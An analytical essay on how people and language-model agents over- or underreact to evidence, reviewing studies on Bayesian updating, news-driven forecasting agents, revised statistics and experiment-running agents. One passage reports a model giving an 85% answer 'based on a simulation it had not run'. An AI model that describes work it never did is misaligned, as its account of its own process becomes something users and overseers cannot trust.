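Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people know which way a signal points but have only a rough sense of how strongly. They also have some idea of how strong signals usually are, and they combine the two. A simple version is

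log(perceived strength) = *β* × log(sensed strength) + (1 − *β*) × log(usual strength)

The noisier a person's sense of a signal's strength, the smaller *β* becomes and the more the person relies on the usual strength. Weak signals then seem stronger than they are, and strong signals seem weaker. The fitted value of *β* is 0.76, and the fitted "usual" signal is correct 64% of the time.

A person who can't measure a signal's strength precisely is right to rely partly on how strong such signals usually are. The earlier agent that was calibrated but couldn't tell a noisy monitor from a good one is an extreme case, with *β* equal to zero. Telling it to be more cautious would reduce its overreaction to the noisy monitor but worsen its underreaction to the good one, so it needs better information about the monitors instead.

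Several experimental results support the explanation. Errors in both directions were larger among people whose perceptions of the same signal varied more, and among people who scored low on a test of careful reasoning. Practice reduced both errors. Augenblick and colleagues also used signals with unequal error rates to test whether people were misreading probabilities rather than signals. The results suggested that people misperceived the signal.

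### The same pattern in prices

Laboratory tasks are artificial and their rewards are small, so Augenblick and colleagues looked for the pattern where people had more at stake. They used more than 5 million transactions from a sports betting market, covering over 20,000 events, and more than 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Both kinds of price imply probabilities, but nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a day's news, so the researchers used the time left until the outcome as a stand-in. Today's news usually reveals a lot about where the index will be tomorrow but little about where it will be in three months.

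They then compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell, the two quantities in the excess-movement test. Long before an option expired, the implied beliefs moved back and forth while uncertainty barely fell, which is overreaction. In the last two weeks before expiry, beliefs moved no more than uncertainty fell. The betting data showed broadly the same pattern.

Noise in the prices could explain some of the early excess, because random errors always add movement. It can't easily explain the shortfall near the end, so the shortfall is the more convincing half of the result. Option prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk, so they measure beliefs imperfectly. In a later version, Augenblick and colleagues added a less abstract experiment, which gave the same result.

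### More causes, more surprise

An outage usually has more than two possible explanations. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) argue in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* that people simplify such problems by focusing on the explanation that the signal most brings to mind, and then process the information with some noise. Focusing on one explanation causes overreaction, while the noise causes underreaction by making people less sensitive to the signal, and which effect is stronger depends on the problem.

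Their example is an asset that is either good, with a 70% chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30% chance. If both types are equally likely, a price rise should raise the probability of "good" from 50% to 70%, but people typically raise it by less. If there are also three intermediate types, with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and all five are equally likely, a price rise should raise the probability of "good" from 20% to only 28%, because a rise is also fairly likely under the intermediate types. People who think mainly of the good asset will raise the probability too much.

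Ba and colleagues tested this by drawing coloured balls from bags whose contents participants knew. People generally underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, but most overreacted when there were three, and the overreaction kept growing up to 11 bags. People also overreacted to surprising signals (those favouring a state with a low prior probability) and underreacted to signals they expected.

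Adding states can also weaken a signal. In the five-type example, a price rise is 2.3 times as likely for a good asset as for a bad one, but only 1.6 times as likely for a good asset as for the average of the other four. Noisy perception of signal strength might therefore produce some of the overreaction by itself. Ba and colleagues found that noise alone accounted for the two-state results, but its explanatory power fell quickly with three or more states. Noise and selective attention together explained the results much better than either alone.

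### What is true and what happens next

People also tend to underreact to a signal when they use it to infer the hidden state that produced it, but overreact to the same signal when they use it to revise a forecast. This difference is called the inference-forecast gap.

Suppose a faulty release causes an average of 100 failed requests an hour and a sound one causes 10. If an alert raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 30%, the forecast should rise from 14.5 failures an hour to about 37. An engineer might correctly estimate the 30% chance but picture only the faulty case and forecast 100, which is far too high.

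The three accounts are compatible, but they predict different results when a tester changes one thing at a time:

| Change to the test | Noisy sense of strength | Salient states and noise | Inference-forecast gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the signal | More overreaction | More overreaction | No prediction |
| Add possible causes, keeping strength fixed | No change | More overreaction | No prediction |
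| Make the signal more surprising | No change | More overreaction | No prediction |
| Ask for a forecast, not a cause | No prediction | No prediction | More overreaction |

The fitted formula and Ba and colleagues' account differ on the original release alert. The alert is a strong signal, with a likelihood ratio of 8, so the formula predicts an answer of about 20% instead of 30%. But the alert is also surprising, because a fault is unlikely beforehand, and Ba and colleagues would expect that to raise the answer. Base-rate neglect would raise it too. If an agent answers 50%, a tester can rule out a noisy sense of strength as the only explanation, but needs other cases, such as ones with more possible causes, to distinguish the effect of attention to surprising signals from base-rate neglect.

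### Do language models do this?

Akke and colleagues mention card-drawing experiments in which language models showed the same pattern as people, overreacting when the signal was weak. They summarize the experiments briefly, without naming the models or reporting effect sizes, so the result needs to be followed up before it can be relied on.

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B about an opponent's poker hand and compared them with exact Bayesian answers. The model's updates were three to six times too large and nearly the same size whatever the evidence, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. In the formula for perceived strength, updates of nearly constant size would mean an exponent close to zero, a far more extreme version of the human error. But random variation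 in the model's answers would also produce large changes mostly unrelated to the evidence, so repeated measurements are needed before anyone can attribute the result to the model misjudging the strength of evidence.

A mock-trial experiment in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) is harder to interpret. Models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The paper attributes this to models discounting later evidence that conflicts with an earlier commitment. But if the models had discounted the weak evidence, it should have had little effect. It looks more like they overreacted to the weak evidence, or averaged the strength of the evidence when they should have added it up.

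Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model saw up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and had to predict the next one. Starting with every bias equally likely, the correct probability of heads after *t* flips is

(1 + number of heads) / (2 + *t*)

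The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger models often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

This differs from the human result, in which the same people made both errors. The model result may also be weaker evidence about belief than it seems, because Samanta and colleagues told each model to answer only A or B, for heads or tails, and treated the probability it gave each letter as its belief. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction for the next flip is heads every time. A model that had learned to give the best answer would put nearly all its probability on heads even if it estimated the bias perfectly, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that overreacts.

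The error also depended on how the flips were presented. Qwen 3B's average error was 26 percentage points when flips arrived one per message and 15 points when they arrived in groups of ten. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that models do update in a Bayesian way after enough examples of a biased coin. Samanta and colleagues reply that this agreement with Bayesian updating depends heavily on circumstances.

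The results of Samanta and colleagues' film-rating task look like an inference-forecast gap. Models had to work out which of four types a user belonged to from a series of ratings, then predict the user's rating of another film. Llama 70B came closer than Llama 3B to the correct probabilities for the user's type, with an average distance of 45 compared with 61, where 0 is perfect, but it was much further off for the next rating, at 53 compared with 28. However, the researchers again measured the probabilities of answer letters, so the same doubt applies.

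Medical triage had four ordered levels: emergency, urgent, observation and routine. Even when the simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, models classified 54% to 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. Larger models tended to classify observation cases as routine. Ba and colleagues would predict something like this, because the extreme states in an ordered set are the most salient.

In another task, models received a Reddit post about a personal conflict piece by piece. They rated the writer less likely to be at fault when a simulated writer told them the story in conversation than when they read the same facts. The difference was greatest early, when the evidence was still ambiguous.

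### Forecasts from a chart

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models forecasting problems that varied in how well the latest value predicted the next one. Each new value equalled a fixed fraction *ρ* of the previous value plus a random shock, so the latest value was useless for forecasting when *ρ* was 0 and the best available forecast when *ρ* was 1. The models saw a chart of 40 past values, made forecasts, and then saw the next value, for five rounds. The researchers used six values of *ρ*, with 100 simulated series for each, and inferred from the forecasts what *ρ* the model seemed to assume.

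People overestimate *ρ* in this task, especially when it is low. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash did the same, so they overreacted most when the latest value was least informative. The models that Bini and colleagues classed as larger (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were close to correct when forecasting one step ahead.

The larger models were not close to correct five steps ahead. The weight on the latest value should then be *ρ* to the fifth power, which is only 0.08 when *ρ* is 0.6. A latest value of 50 would justify a forecast of 30 for the next step but only 4 for the fifth. The larger models also assumed too much persistence here, and the error was again greater at low values of *ρ*. This is the clearest evidence that the same model can react correctly to a strong signal and overreact to a weak one, though it does not show underreaction to strong signals.

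When Bini and colleagues also gave the models the equation and its parameters, the larger models' one-step forecasts became more biased, so not knowing how strong the signal was wasn't their only problem. But all these models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without the long reasoning that current models can do.

### News without a stated reliability

In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to play either the manager of a household's finances or the head of a company. Each model began with an expectation of 3% growth in income or profit, then received two pieces of news, one about its own income or firm and one about the national economy. Each piece of news was either a 5% rise or a 5% fall. They ran 720 trials and fitted a version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an existing estimate with noisy measurements.

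Every model, in every role, gave more weight to news about its own situation than to news about the economy, although DeepSeek as a household weighted the two almost equally. That is reasonable, but the models disagreed about how much weight the news deserved. As the household, Gemini gave news about its own income a weight of 0.88, while DeepSeek gave it 0.40.

Wang and Liu conclude that the models also gave their prior expectations too little weight, with estimates from 0.48 to 0.89. The design can't support this conclusion because the starting expectation was always 3%, so the fitted prior weight is the average answer divided by 3. For GPT-4o acting as a household, the four average answers were 7.02, −4.95, 2.38 and 1.25. Their mean is about 1.43, and dividing it by 3 gives the reported weight of 0.48.

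Wang and Liu did not state how reliable the news was, so nobody can calculate the correct weights or tell which model came closest to them. The experiment does show how much models can differ when they have to judge reliability themselves. Fine-tuning reduced the departures from the Kalman filter but did not eliminate them.

### When the likelihoods are known

The protein experiments by Filbry and colleagues avoid that difficulty because the models received the exact probability distributions. The experiments used five invented worlds, each with eight kinds of protein and six possible tests. Each protein in each world was the right answer once, making 40 runs.

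In a smaller example, four proteins began with equal probabilities, and a single test made two of them practically impossible. The correct probabilities for the other two were 96.7% and 3.3%. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B-it answered 64.3% and 35.7%. It ranked the proteins correctly, but its log-odds between those two moved only about 17% as far as they should have. With reasoning, it calculated each likelihood in turn and gave the exact answer.

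Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite error in a harder world. After two tests, the correct probability of a protein called Somatoplexin was 26%, barely above its starting value of 25%. Reasoning without a tool, Gemini answered 85%, based on a simulation it had not run. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and gave Somatoplexin and one other protein a probability of zero. That is a serious mistake early in an investigation, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With Python, Gemini answered 27%.

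Filbry and colleagues found both underreaction to strong evidence and overreaction to weak evidence, but in different models and for reasons that differ from the human one. Gemma had no chance to do the calculation, and Gemini could not carry it out. Both errors disappeared when the calculation was done correctly.

The remaining errors in the simpler worlds were mostly arithmetic mistakes or cases where a model ran out of space before finishing. Models also kept checking correct answers for thousands of words or symbols. During an outage, that checking could take more time than the answer is worth.

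Filbry and colleagues ran a second set of tests with the game Twenty Questions, in which a model has to identify an animal. The model itself supplied the likelihoods by answering questions such as whether a given animal swims. Reasoning again brought the models' updates closer to Bayes' rule, and Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. An earlier system used the model only for individual likelihoods and did the rest of the calculation in a separate program. With current reasoning models, that system did no better than the model alone.

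### Arithmetic or judgment?

These results suggest that capable models can do the arithmetic but still have difficulty judging how diagnostic messy evidence is. This argument depends on three premises, and some are better supported than others.

This argument assumes that models can update correctly when they have the likelihoods. Filbry and colleagues provide good evidence for this, as do the near-perfect scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol when Shao and colleagues gave them every parameter. The Twenty Questions comparison also supports it, because using a separate program for the arithmetic did not improve the results, as it should have if arithmetic were still the weak point. The assumption holds only for an agent that has time to reason or run code.

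The same models must also misjudge how diagnostic evidence is when nobody supplies the numbers, and the evidence for this is thinner. Shao and colleagues ran a test that described the correlation in words, but it can't settle the question because no reader could have recovered the exact figure. Filbry and colleagues found that models' judgments about real events were unstable. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% probability that it would not. Most sets of related questions produced contradictions like this for nearly every model and rule they tested. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma contradicted itself in only one of 30 cases. A noisy sense of probability would produce this kind of instability, but the models were making forecasts, not estimating how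 diagnostic a piece of evidence was.

The last premise, that misjudging the source causes the wrong answers, is the weakest. Models sometimes judge a source correctly but fail to use that judgment, which is a different failure from an arithmetic error. In the triage task, some simulated patients exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down. The strongest models gave about 80% probability to the patient's true style, yet their errors in judging urgency stayed roughly constant as the conversation went on. Stating the inferred style in the question reduced several models' errors. GPT-5.5 similarly recognised that a second paper covered the same trial but still gave it too much credit.

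A tester can separate the possibilities by asking an agent for its own likelihood ratio. On the log-odds scale,

total error = (agent's change − log of its own ratio) + (log of its own ratio − log of the true ratio)

The first bracket is the error in applying the judgment, and the second is the error in the judgment itself. Suppose an alert with a true ratio of 8 arrives as a confused set of log messages, and the agent raises its estimate that a release is faulty from 5% to 14% when it should have reached 30%. If it rated the messages as three times more likely after a faulty release, it misjudged the evidence but correctly calculated 14% from that judgment. If it rated them as eight times more likely, it judged the evidence correctly but raised its estimate too little.

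The tester should ask for the ratio in a separate copy of the context that omits the base rate, so that the agent can't work backwards from its answer. To find the true ratio, the tester has to use an archive that includes sound releases and false alarms, and count how often similar messages followed each kind of release.

The claim about judgment would be wrong if leading models, with time to reason, gave accurate ratios for messy evidence but still reached wrong probabilities. It would also be doubtful if a separate program got better results from the models' own ratios than the models did, or if adding the true ratio to the same messages did not correct the models' answers, since the claim implies that this should remove nearly all the errors. If a noisy sense of how strong the evidence is causes the misjudgments, the agent's own ratios should be too high for weak evidence and too low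 for strong evidence, as they are for people.

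## Forecasters reading the news

News articles do not come with hit rates and false-alarm rates, so a forecaster who reads that a rail strike "could end within days" has to judge how much more often such reports appear before a settlement than before another month of strikes. Automated forecasters built on language models have the same problem, and earlier steps select and condense what the model reads before it makes its final judgment.

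### From articles to a probability

Suppose a language model is asked whether a strike will end by Friday. It writes several search queries, and a search program returns articles published before the forecast date. The model rates each article's relevance and summarizes the most relevant ones. It then reasons from the summary to a probability, usually several times, and the system takes the median. For *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) built three forecasters this way from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A search returned 20 articles, the model rated them from 1 to 6, and the basic version kept up to ten that scored at least 4.

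A first report can gain or lose weight at each step. Newspapers report when talks resume or collapse, but rarely when nothing happens. Days without news are also evidence, like the quiet five minutes after a software release, but a search for articles can't return them. If ten outlets reprint the same agency story, the copies can also fill the search results and push out the one report with an independent source.

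Relevance is also a poor guide to how much an article should change a forecaster's belief. A columnist's guess that the strike will end by Friday directly addresses the question, but columnists may make that guess about as often before talks break down as before a deal, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A notice that the union has booked a hall for Thursday's vote could be much stronger evidence but get a lower relevance rating.

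The summary can lose details that matter to the final judgment. "One official who was not in the room says the two sides may be close" easily becomes "the two sides are close". Taking the median of several answers doesn't fix this, because every answer starts from the same summary.

### One article, five articles and the publisher's name

Lu and Zhang tested their forecasters on 500 forecasting questions from the ForecastBench collection after the outcomes were known. One extra article that favoured "yes" raised the basic forecaster's forecast by an average of 13 percentage points, and five such articles raised it by about 21 points. For comparison, two runs with identical articles differed by 6 points on average, in either direction.

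The publisher's name made almost no difference. The five articles raised forecasts by 21.5 points when they were labeled as coming from a major news agency, 21.2 points when labeled as coming from an obscure website, and 21.4 points when labeled as coming from one of the outlets most common in the archive. In effect, the forecaster gave every publisher the same likelihood ratio. Lu and Zhang found that it never took the publisher into account in its reasoning.

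Average forecasts also rose with the number of articles, from 20% when the system had kept none to 46% when it had kept three to five. Some of that rise could be reasonable, since events that are about to happen may attract more coverage. But only 15% of the questions resolved "yes", and adding five balanced articles to the same questions raised the basic forecaster's average by about 4 points, even though articles that favour neither side shouldn't raise it.

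Adding articles worsened the basic forecaster's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127. The articles did make the forecaster slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, so it was extracting some information from the news. But it also treated coverage itself as a reason to say "yes", which made its forecasts less accurate overall.

### EvolveCast and the missing reaction

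These forecasters changed their forecasts too easily. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, report nearly the opposite for models of similar size. Their test, EvolveCast, uses yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers took a user's comment on a question as a hint that news had arrived. They then searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment, which gave them 1,613 pairs of questions and news items.

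The researchers tested three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and three matching models without the extra reasoning training. Each model answered each question once as of the day it opened, with no news, and once as of the date of a news article, with the article's title and headline. They then compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast between the same two dates.

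Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models often moved in the right direction but not far enough. The first part of that conclusion overstates the results. When the researchers sorted the changes into up, down and still, the models' stated probabilities agreed with the crowd in 22% to 35% of cases, compared with 33% for random choice. The models did better when asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, with the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model agreeing with the crowd 49% of the time. But the larger models strongly favoured "still", so some of their matches may only reflect cases in which the crowd didn't move.

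The evidence that the models shifted too little is also indirect. A model's shift typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 points, but the researchers measured this with squared errors, which are the same whether a model moves too little or too much. The models were further from the crowd after reading the news than before, but that could happen if the crowd moved and the models didn't, or if the models moved the wrong way.

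Two details of the scoring make this harder to sort out. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so their smallest possible step was about ten points, while any movement in the crowd's forecast counted as a change. If a headline justified a rise from 40% to 43%, a model that judged it perfectly would give the same whole number twice and get no credit. The researchers also converted the crowd's probability *P* before making the comparison:

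crowd confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−log₂(2*P*)))

This leaves 50% at 0.50 but turns 90% into 0.70. If the crowd went from 50% to 90% and a model matched it exactly, the model would appear to move twice as far as it should.

The result with several news items is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. When the researchers supplied every update since the question opened, rather than just the latest, agreement with the crowd fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 34% to 30% for the larger one. It hardly changed for the smallest model. When asked only for a direction, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted a rise in 278 cases where the crowd had stayed still, up from 221 with a single item. So a model that mostly predicted no change after one headline could, after several, start predicting movement where there was none. This fits Lu and Zhang's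 finding that more articles push forecasts up.

### Is the crowd's shift a fair standard?

EvolveCast compares models with a crowd, which can be a useful standard, but the two respond to different information. The crowd's shift reflects everything that happened between the question's opening and the article's publication, including the passing of time, while the model gets only one headline in the main test.

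Suppose the crowd's forecast rises from 30% to 60% over two months, and the last article justifies only five points of that rise. A model that moves five points has weighed the article correctly, but the test records it as 25 points short, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to underreact.

The models did no better on the fairer version, which includes all the updates, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Even in that version, the models were given only titles and headlines picked out through users' comments, while the people on Metaculus could read whatever they liked. EvolveCast shows that these small models were bad at tracking a crowd, but it doesn't establish how far each article should have moved their forecasts.

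*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests forecasts about events in Freeciv, a strategy game. For future work, it proposes replaying the same starting position many times to find how often each event occurs, so that forecasts could be judged without comparing them to a crowd's. It also proposes, as future work, releasing reports in stages to see how models revise their forecasts.

### Rumours and recent headlines

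In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested larger models on 150 questions from prediction sites, 25 on each of six subjects. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered each question without news and then with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created.

News helped in some subjects and hurt in others. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. With 25 questions per subject, each of those changes amounts to seven questions. Over all six subjects, the effects nearly cancelled out:

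| Model | Correct without news, out of 150 | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 94 |

Only GPT-5, the newest of the four models, became more accurate overall, and its accuracy didn't fall in any subject. The differences are too small to be strong evidence.

The Brier scores in the paper are hard to use. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly without news, but its Brier score was 0.40. The score could not have exceeded 0.34 if every probability had favored the answer it was given with, so some of the probabilities must have favored the opposite answer.

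Karkar and Chopra give an example of what they call rumour overweighting. One question asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered "no" with 85% confidence. After reading headlines suggesting that such tariffs were likely, it answered "yes" with 65% confidence, and it was wrong. Going from a 15% chance to a 65% chance implies a likelihood ratio of more than ten. That seems much too high for talk of a tariff, because governments float far more tariffs than they impose.

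The paper's example of recency bias is weaker. The question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on a date in June. A model that had answered "no" with a figure of 0.34 switched to "yes" at 0.54 after reading about record highs. If 0.34 was its probability of "yes", the headlines moved it by a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, and an event with a 54% chance fails to happen nearly half the time. In a third case, the model read snippets about a trucking show with the same initials as the academic programme in the question. This was a retrieval failure, since articles about the wrong event should not move the forecast at all. The paper doesn't report how often any of these errors occurred, so the cases show how a headline can mislead a model, but not that models generally overreact to headlines.

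### Three months of news

The best evidence on newer models comes from Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026). *FutureSim* replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. Agents could search about 7 million articles, but none from later than the simulated date. They forecast the answers to 330 open-ended questions, which meant thinking of the possible answers as well as estimating their probabilities. They could revise their forecasts at any time.

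GPT-5.5 did much better than the results for EvolveCast's small models would suggest. On several questions that also had betting markets on Polymarket, its revisions moved with the market price and occasionally ahead of it. Its forecasts about Nepal's next prime minister followed the same path as the market, but slightly later. Goel and colleagues attribute the delay to the lack of social media posts in the archive. These are only a handful of markets, and GPT-5.5 did badly on others, but a model that can follow a market through a series of news reports can do better than chance at choosing which direction to revise its forecast.

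Agents could also underreact by holding on to a bad starting point, in contrast to the jumpiness in the tariff example. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues replaced each agent's first forecasts with those of the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all improved on them, but after three months none had reached zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though the agents knew they were scoring below it. When GPT-5.5 made its own forecasts, it scored above zero on the first day, so it was capable of better answers and had plenty of time to give them.

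The same models could also revise their forecasts too much. Goel and colleagues tested what happened when agents couldn't save notes. After a search returned weak or stale articles, these agents tended to restart their reasoning and drift towards a plausible but unsupported answer, while agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier estimate. General caution doesn't solve the problem either. GLM 5.1 was rarely overconfident when wrong, but it revised its forecasts least and performed poorly.

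OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the scores will be out of date. The useful lesson is that the agent revised its forecast too little when it had a written one in front of it, and too much when it had no record of one.

### What good human forecasters do

Research on people suggests that small, frequent revisions avoid both errors. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used data from a four-year tournament with over 400,000 predictions to measure separately how often forecasters revised, how far they moved each time, and how often they confirmed an existing forecast instead of changing it. Accurate forecasters tended to revise often and by small amounts. Forecasters who changed their forecasts, rather than confirming them, also improved more over time. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists both frequent updating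 and time spent deliberating among the behaviours that predicted accuracy.

Those are correlations, and people who follow a subject closely will naturally revise more often. An experiment provides slightly better evidence of a cause. The researchers write in Scientific American that they randomly assigned about half of their forecasters to an hour of training. The trained group then made smaller, more frequent changes and was more accurate. The training may have improved their revising and their accuracy separately, so this doesn't prove that small changes cause accuracy.

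Advising forecasters to make small updates is bad advice unless they also update often. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% and ends up certain has a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of 0.25 on average. If each change is five points, that takes an average of 100 changes, many of which reverse earlier ones. Someone could also go from 50% to 100% in ten five-point steps, but if they usually moved this way, anyone could predict their next step, and they would fail the martingale test. An agent with a rule to "update in small steps" could easily fall into this pattern, especially if it reads the news once a week.

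Sometimes the right response to news is to leave a forecast unchanged. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who barely changed their forecasts after prominent news when the Federal Reserve itself had given no signal. They turned out to be right. This is a single case chosen by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions.

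### When the first figure is already a forecast

How much to discount a first report depends on how its publisher produced it. Economists have studied this with official statistics, which agencies publish early and then revise. In *News or Noise?* (1986), Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro asked which of two descriptions fits the early estimates of American national output:

noisy measurement: first figure = true value + error

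best forecast: true value = first figure + later news

If the first figure is a noisy measurement, its error is unrelated to the true value. Unusually high first figures then tend to contain positive errors, and the agency tends to revise them down. A reader should pull the figure towards the usual value, giving it a weight of

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

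If growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the first figure's measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the first figure should get a weight of 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. A first figure of 4% should then lead to an estimate of 3.6%.

But the agency may already have made that adjustment. If 4% is its best forecast of the final figure, later revisions should average zero, and the right estimate is 4%. A reader who adjusts it again to 3.6% is underreacting. Mankiw and Shapiro found that the early output figures behaved largely like best forecasts. In earlier work with David Runkle, they had found that preliminary money supply figures behaved more like noisy measurements, so the two series needed different treatment.

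A forecasting agent reads both measurements and forecasts. A first count of the injured, a single poll and a monitor's reading are measurements. Market prices and central bank projections are forecasts, and the people who make them have usually taken base rates into account. An agent that discounts every first figure will therefore underreact to the forecasts, while taking every first figure at face value will make it overreact to the measurements.

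A tester can check whether first figures are noisy measurements by comparing each one with its later revision. If high first figures tend to be revised down, they are noisy. If the first figure doesn't predict the direction of the revision, it passes a version of the martingale test. The comparison requires an archive of the figures as originally published, because many databases keep only the latest version.

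### Writing the belief down

Giving an agent a market price tests whether it can tell when to leave a good forecast alone. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gave agents the current market price and let them search for up to ten steps. One version kept an explicit record of its belief and rewrote it at every step. The record contained a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Another version had the same tools and history but no such record.

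Murphy scored them on an index where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 50. On 200 market questions, using the market price alone as the forecast scored 81.5.

| Model | Without a running belief | With a running belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 |

Without the record, all three models did slightly worse than if they had repeated the price they were given. They found news and moved away from a price that probably already reflected it. The record helped both Gemini models but not GPT-5.4, and Murphy doesn't know why. It also made Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers more consistent, cutting the spread between runs on the same question from 9.4 points to 3.0. Part of the benefit may therefore come from less random variation rather than better weighting of evidence.

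An agent that keeps a running belief can still make large swings. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent started at 50% and dropped to 5% after its first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then jumped to 65% on finding that President Trump had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label, as though that evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 35. It was still at 65% seven steps later, but its submitted answer was 28%, which was closer to the truth because the name did not appear in time. No new article prompted the drop. The agent already knew that the site used fixed map images that someone would have to edit by hand, and it finally gave that fact weight.

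Murphy also tried having a program do the updating instead of the model. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen and, in a separate call, if it were not. The program turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio and applied Bayes' rule. On 80 questions, the best version worked only after the program multiplied the logarithm of each ratio by 0.35, which reduced a ratio of 8 to about 2. Its Brier score was then 0.117, better than the 0.136 of the starting estimates but worse than the 0.088 of the agent that updated its belief in words. Asking the model for the ratio directly gave even worse results, with ratios that were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

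Exact arithmetic on the model's own ratings did worse than the model's unaided judgment, which supports the suspicion that judging the evidence is harder for models than doing the arithmetic. The 0.35 shouldn't be taken as a measure of exaggeration, because articles found in successive searches overlap and some shrinking is needed to avoid counting the same facts twice. Murphy also chose the figure on the same 80 questions, which makes the method look better than it is.

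### Accurate forecasts, untested revisions

Automated forecasters have almost caught up with professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, which is well within what chance could produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A 20-point gap means that the bots typically gave that outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did, in relative terms, and a 0.26-point gap means 0.3% lower. Professionals still hold the top four individual places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion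 using different questions.

Forecasting tournaments don't always test how well a forecaster revises its predictions. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, each question in the tournament held earlier in 2026 was open to bots for an hour and a half, and Metaculus scored the forecast that stood when the question closed. A bot could read everything available and answer once, without ever having to decide how a new report should change an earlier forecast.

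An agent can also react badly to a report and still give a good final answer. Suppose the evidence supports 20% before a report and 40% after it. An agent that would have said 10% before the report and says 40% after it gets a perfect grade when the question closes, although its reaction coefficient is 1.8. Its overreaction cancelled out its initial error, which won't happen on every question.

Habits that raise a tournament score may even make agents worse at revising their forecasts. Metaculus prompts its own bots with the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible when two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolve "no", as they did in the spring, but it could delay an agent's response to the first true report of a change.

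Goel and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's accuracy when it revised its forecasts and when it answered only once. When it worked through the three months day by day, its top answer was right for 24.8% of the questions. When it answered each question from scratch one day before the outcome, it was right for 31.2%. With no new articles after the start, it was right for 17.9%. Daily revision therefore achieved only about half of the improvement possible with the news. Some of the shortfall may be due to neglect rather than reluctance to revise, since the agent revising daily had 330 questions to track, while the one answering from scratch could concentrate on one at a time.

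## Early results in experiments that agents run

Unlike a forecaster, an agent that runs experiments chooses which results to collect and when to stop. Both choices can make early results look better than they are, even if the agent reads every number correctly.

### Why early winners disappoint

Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a prompt on ten tasks each, and every version has a true success rate of 50%. On average, the highest-scoring version will succeed on 7.9 of its ten tasks. If the agent reports that score as the version's success rate, the estimate will be too high because the agent picked the highest of 20 small samples. On ten new tasks, that version should succeed about five times.

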